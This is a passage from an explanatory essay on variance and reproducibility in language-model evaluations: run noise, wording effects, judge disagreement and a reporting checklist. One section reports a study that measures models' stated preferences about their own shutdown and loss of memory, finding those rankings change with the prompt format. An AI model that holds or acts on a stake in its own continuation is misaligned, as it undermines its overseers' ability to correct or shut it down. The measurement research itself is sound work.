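However, these are effects within each combination of benchmark and system, so they capture only luck that raises or lowers a whole run. If a model answered 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, all the variation between its runs would be chance, but good and bad luck on different questions would nearly cancel out in the total. The repeat effect would be about 1% of the variance, and the other 99% would go into the residual, the part the analysis leaves unexplained.

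In *ReasonBENCH*, the residual was 26.7% of the variance for the models and 24.8% for the strategies. The analysis had already accounted for how hard each item was and how well each system did on it, so most of the residual was probably run noise on individual items. The paper does not draw this conclusion and leaves variation within a problem to future work. If the conclusion is right, run noise made up about a quarter of the variance, which is within the range that Haase and colleagues found.

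Messing divided the variance of a final average instead of that of a single response. In a test of safety ratings, three judge models rated 141 stored responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and run noise for less than 0.5%. Run noise was large in individual ratings but had mostly averaged out. The same happens in the buyer's example, where run noise is 57% of the variance of one model's single responses but only 12% of the variance of its average over 50 prompts run ten times each. The safety test repeated the judges' ratings of stored responses, so it did not measure how much the rated models' responses would vary.

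On MMLU, differences between questions were the largest part, at 72.2% within subject categories, while the terms involving wording came to 2.7%. Messing left out a fifth wording that did not tell the model to answer with a letter. Many answers to that wording ran too long, and the software cut them off. Counting them as wrong would have raised the wording share to 70%. Leaving that wording out was reasonable because it changed the answer format, but a wording share means little unless the reader can see the wordings.

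To compare noise with the differences between models, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten survey questions on values, such as trust and national pride. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over ten random seeds to the standard deviation over 30 wordings, then divided the total by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1, which they take to mean that noise exceeds the cultural signal, in 49 of 117 cases (42%).

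The 42% is only a rough guide. Nguyen and Ahmad add standard deviations, which they acknowledge overstates the noise. Two independent sources that each have a standard deviation of 0.6 combine to 0.85, which is below the threshold of 1, but adding them gives 1.2. The GPT models ran at their default temperatures with one response per wording, so their wording figure already contains run noise, which the method counts again. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method understates the noise because it sets run noise to zero. It does so because Anthropic's API has no seed setting to vary, so the zero isn't evidence that the model is stable. The researchers also varied the seeds on only one wording, which may not be typical of the other 29.

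Testers shouldn't copy these percentages into a plan for ambiguous prompts. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the run variance is about 0.05 if the model responds one way 95% of the time and 0.25 if it is evenly split. Prompts that divide a model will therefore have more run noise than benchmark questions it nearly always gets right. Messing notes that the demonstrations did not include ambiguous tasks that need open-ended reasoning. Within the safety test, run noise was about 30 times as large for sex crimes as for specialised advice, so a single average can hide the prompts where repeats matter most. The method still applies, as does the advice to run a pilot on the prompts and models the tester plans to use.

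### Five ways of asking what a model prefers

The method of asking can also add variance. Earlier studies of AI preferences disagreed about how coherent those preferences are, but they used different models, questions and methods, so readers could not tell which difference was responsible. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and questions the same and changed only the method.

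The questions concerned 15 outcomes for the model itself, such as shutdown, losing its memory between conversations and being free to leave a distressing interaction. Eight models considered them through five instruments, or prompt formats for eliciting a preference:

- The model chose between two outcomes.
- The model predicted which of two outcomes it would choose.
- The model could collect points by accepting an outcome, whose intensity rose in numbered steps until it stopped taking the points.
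- The model faced the same kind of offer, with the intensity described in words.
- The model said how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

Hung repeated each measurement five times and calculated how well a model's ranking of the 15 outcomes generalises across instruments. The coefficient was 0.348, and raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model's ranking from another's was common to all the instruments, and the other 87.6% depended on which instrument the model answered. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the instrument-dependent share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the 87.6%.

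More repeats would have helped little. The published figures imply that unlimited repeats with the same five instruments would raise the coefficient only from 0.348 to about 0.41, and that five repeats with a single instrument would give about 0.10.

Three of the eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis, so the coefficient describes only the other five. Hung also put each model's scores on a common scale within each instrument, so the result describes the order of a model's preferences, not their strength. The instruments may measure partly different things, as choosing and pricing did with gambles, so a low coefficient doesn't show that the answers are random.

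An evaluator can present the folder prompt as a forced choice between "ask" and "delete", as a question with a free-text reply, or as a run with real files. These are three different tests. A company that will connect the model to its files needs only the run with real files. Someone who claims that a model is cautious in general should show that the claim holds under all three.

### What another team needs to repeat the test

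Readers need to know which sources of variance an interval covers. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for AI agents, account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Messing's reanalysis found that these intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Wider intervals that also accounted for variation across tasks and agent software separated none.

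The table lists what a report should contain, with invented details for a test of 50 office instructions, including the folder prompt.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does this model ask, across the unclear instructions that office staff type? |
| Model | Dated version name, provider, and the time of every run |
| Prompts | Full text of the 50 prompts and their clear versions, the number of candidates (400), and the selection rule |
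| Wordings | Full text of all five wordings of each prompt, and the results of the check that they are equivalent |
| Context | System prompt, tool descriptions, a copy of the folder, and whether memory was off |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p, reasoning level, output limit, seeds and caching |
| Design | 50 prompts, five wordings and two runs of each, in shuffled order, with a fresh instance for every run |
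| Sorting | Category rules, the judge's version and instructions, and its error rates against human labels |
| Missing data | Number of unusable replies for each model and prompt, and how the tester counted them |
| Results | Response rate for each prompt and wording, the variance from each source, and what each interval covers |
| Files | Every raw reply and tool output, and the scoring code with its version number |

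A second team can use this record to run the same 50 prompts again. If it gets a similar average, the first result was not a fluke of the random draws. The team can also use the record to test the broader claim about unclear instructions, but it then has to collect new prompts with the same selection rule and check whether the average is still similar.
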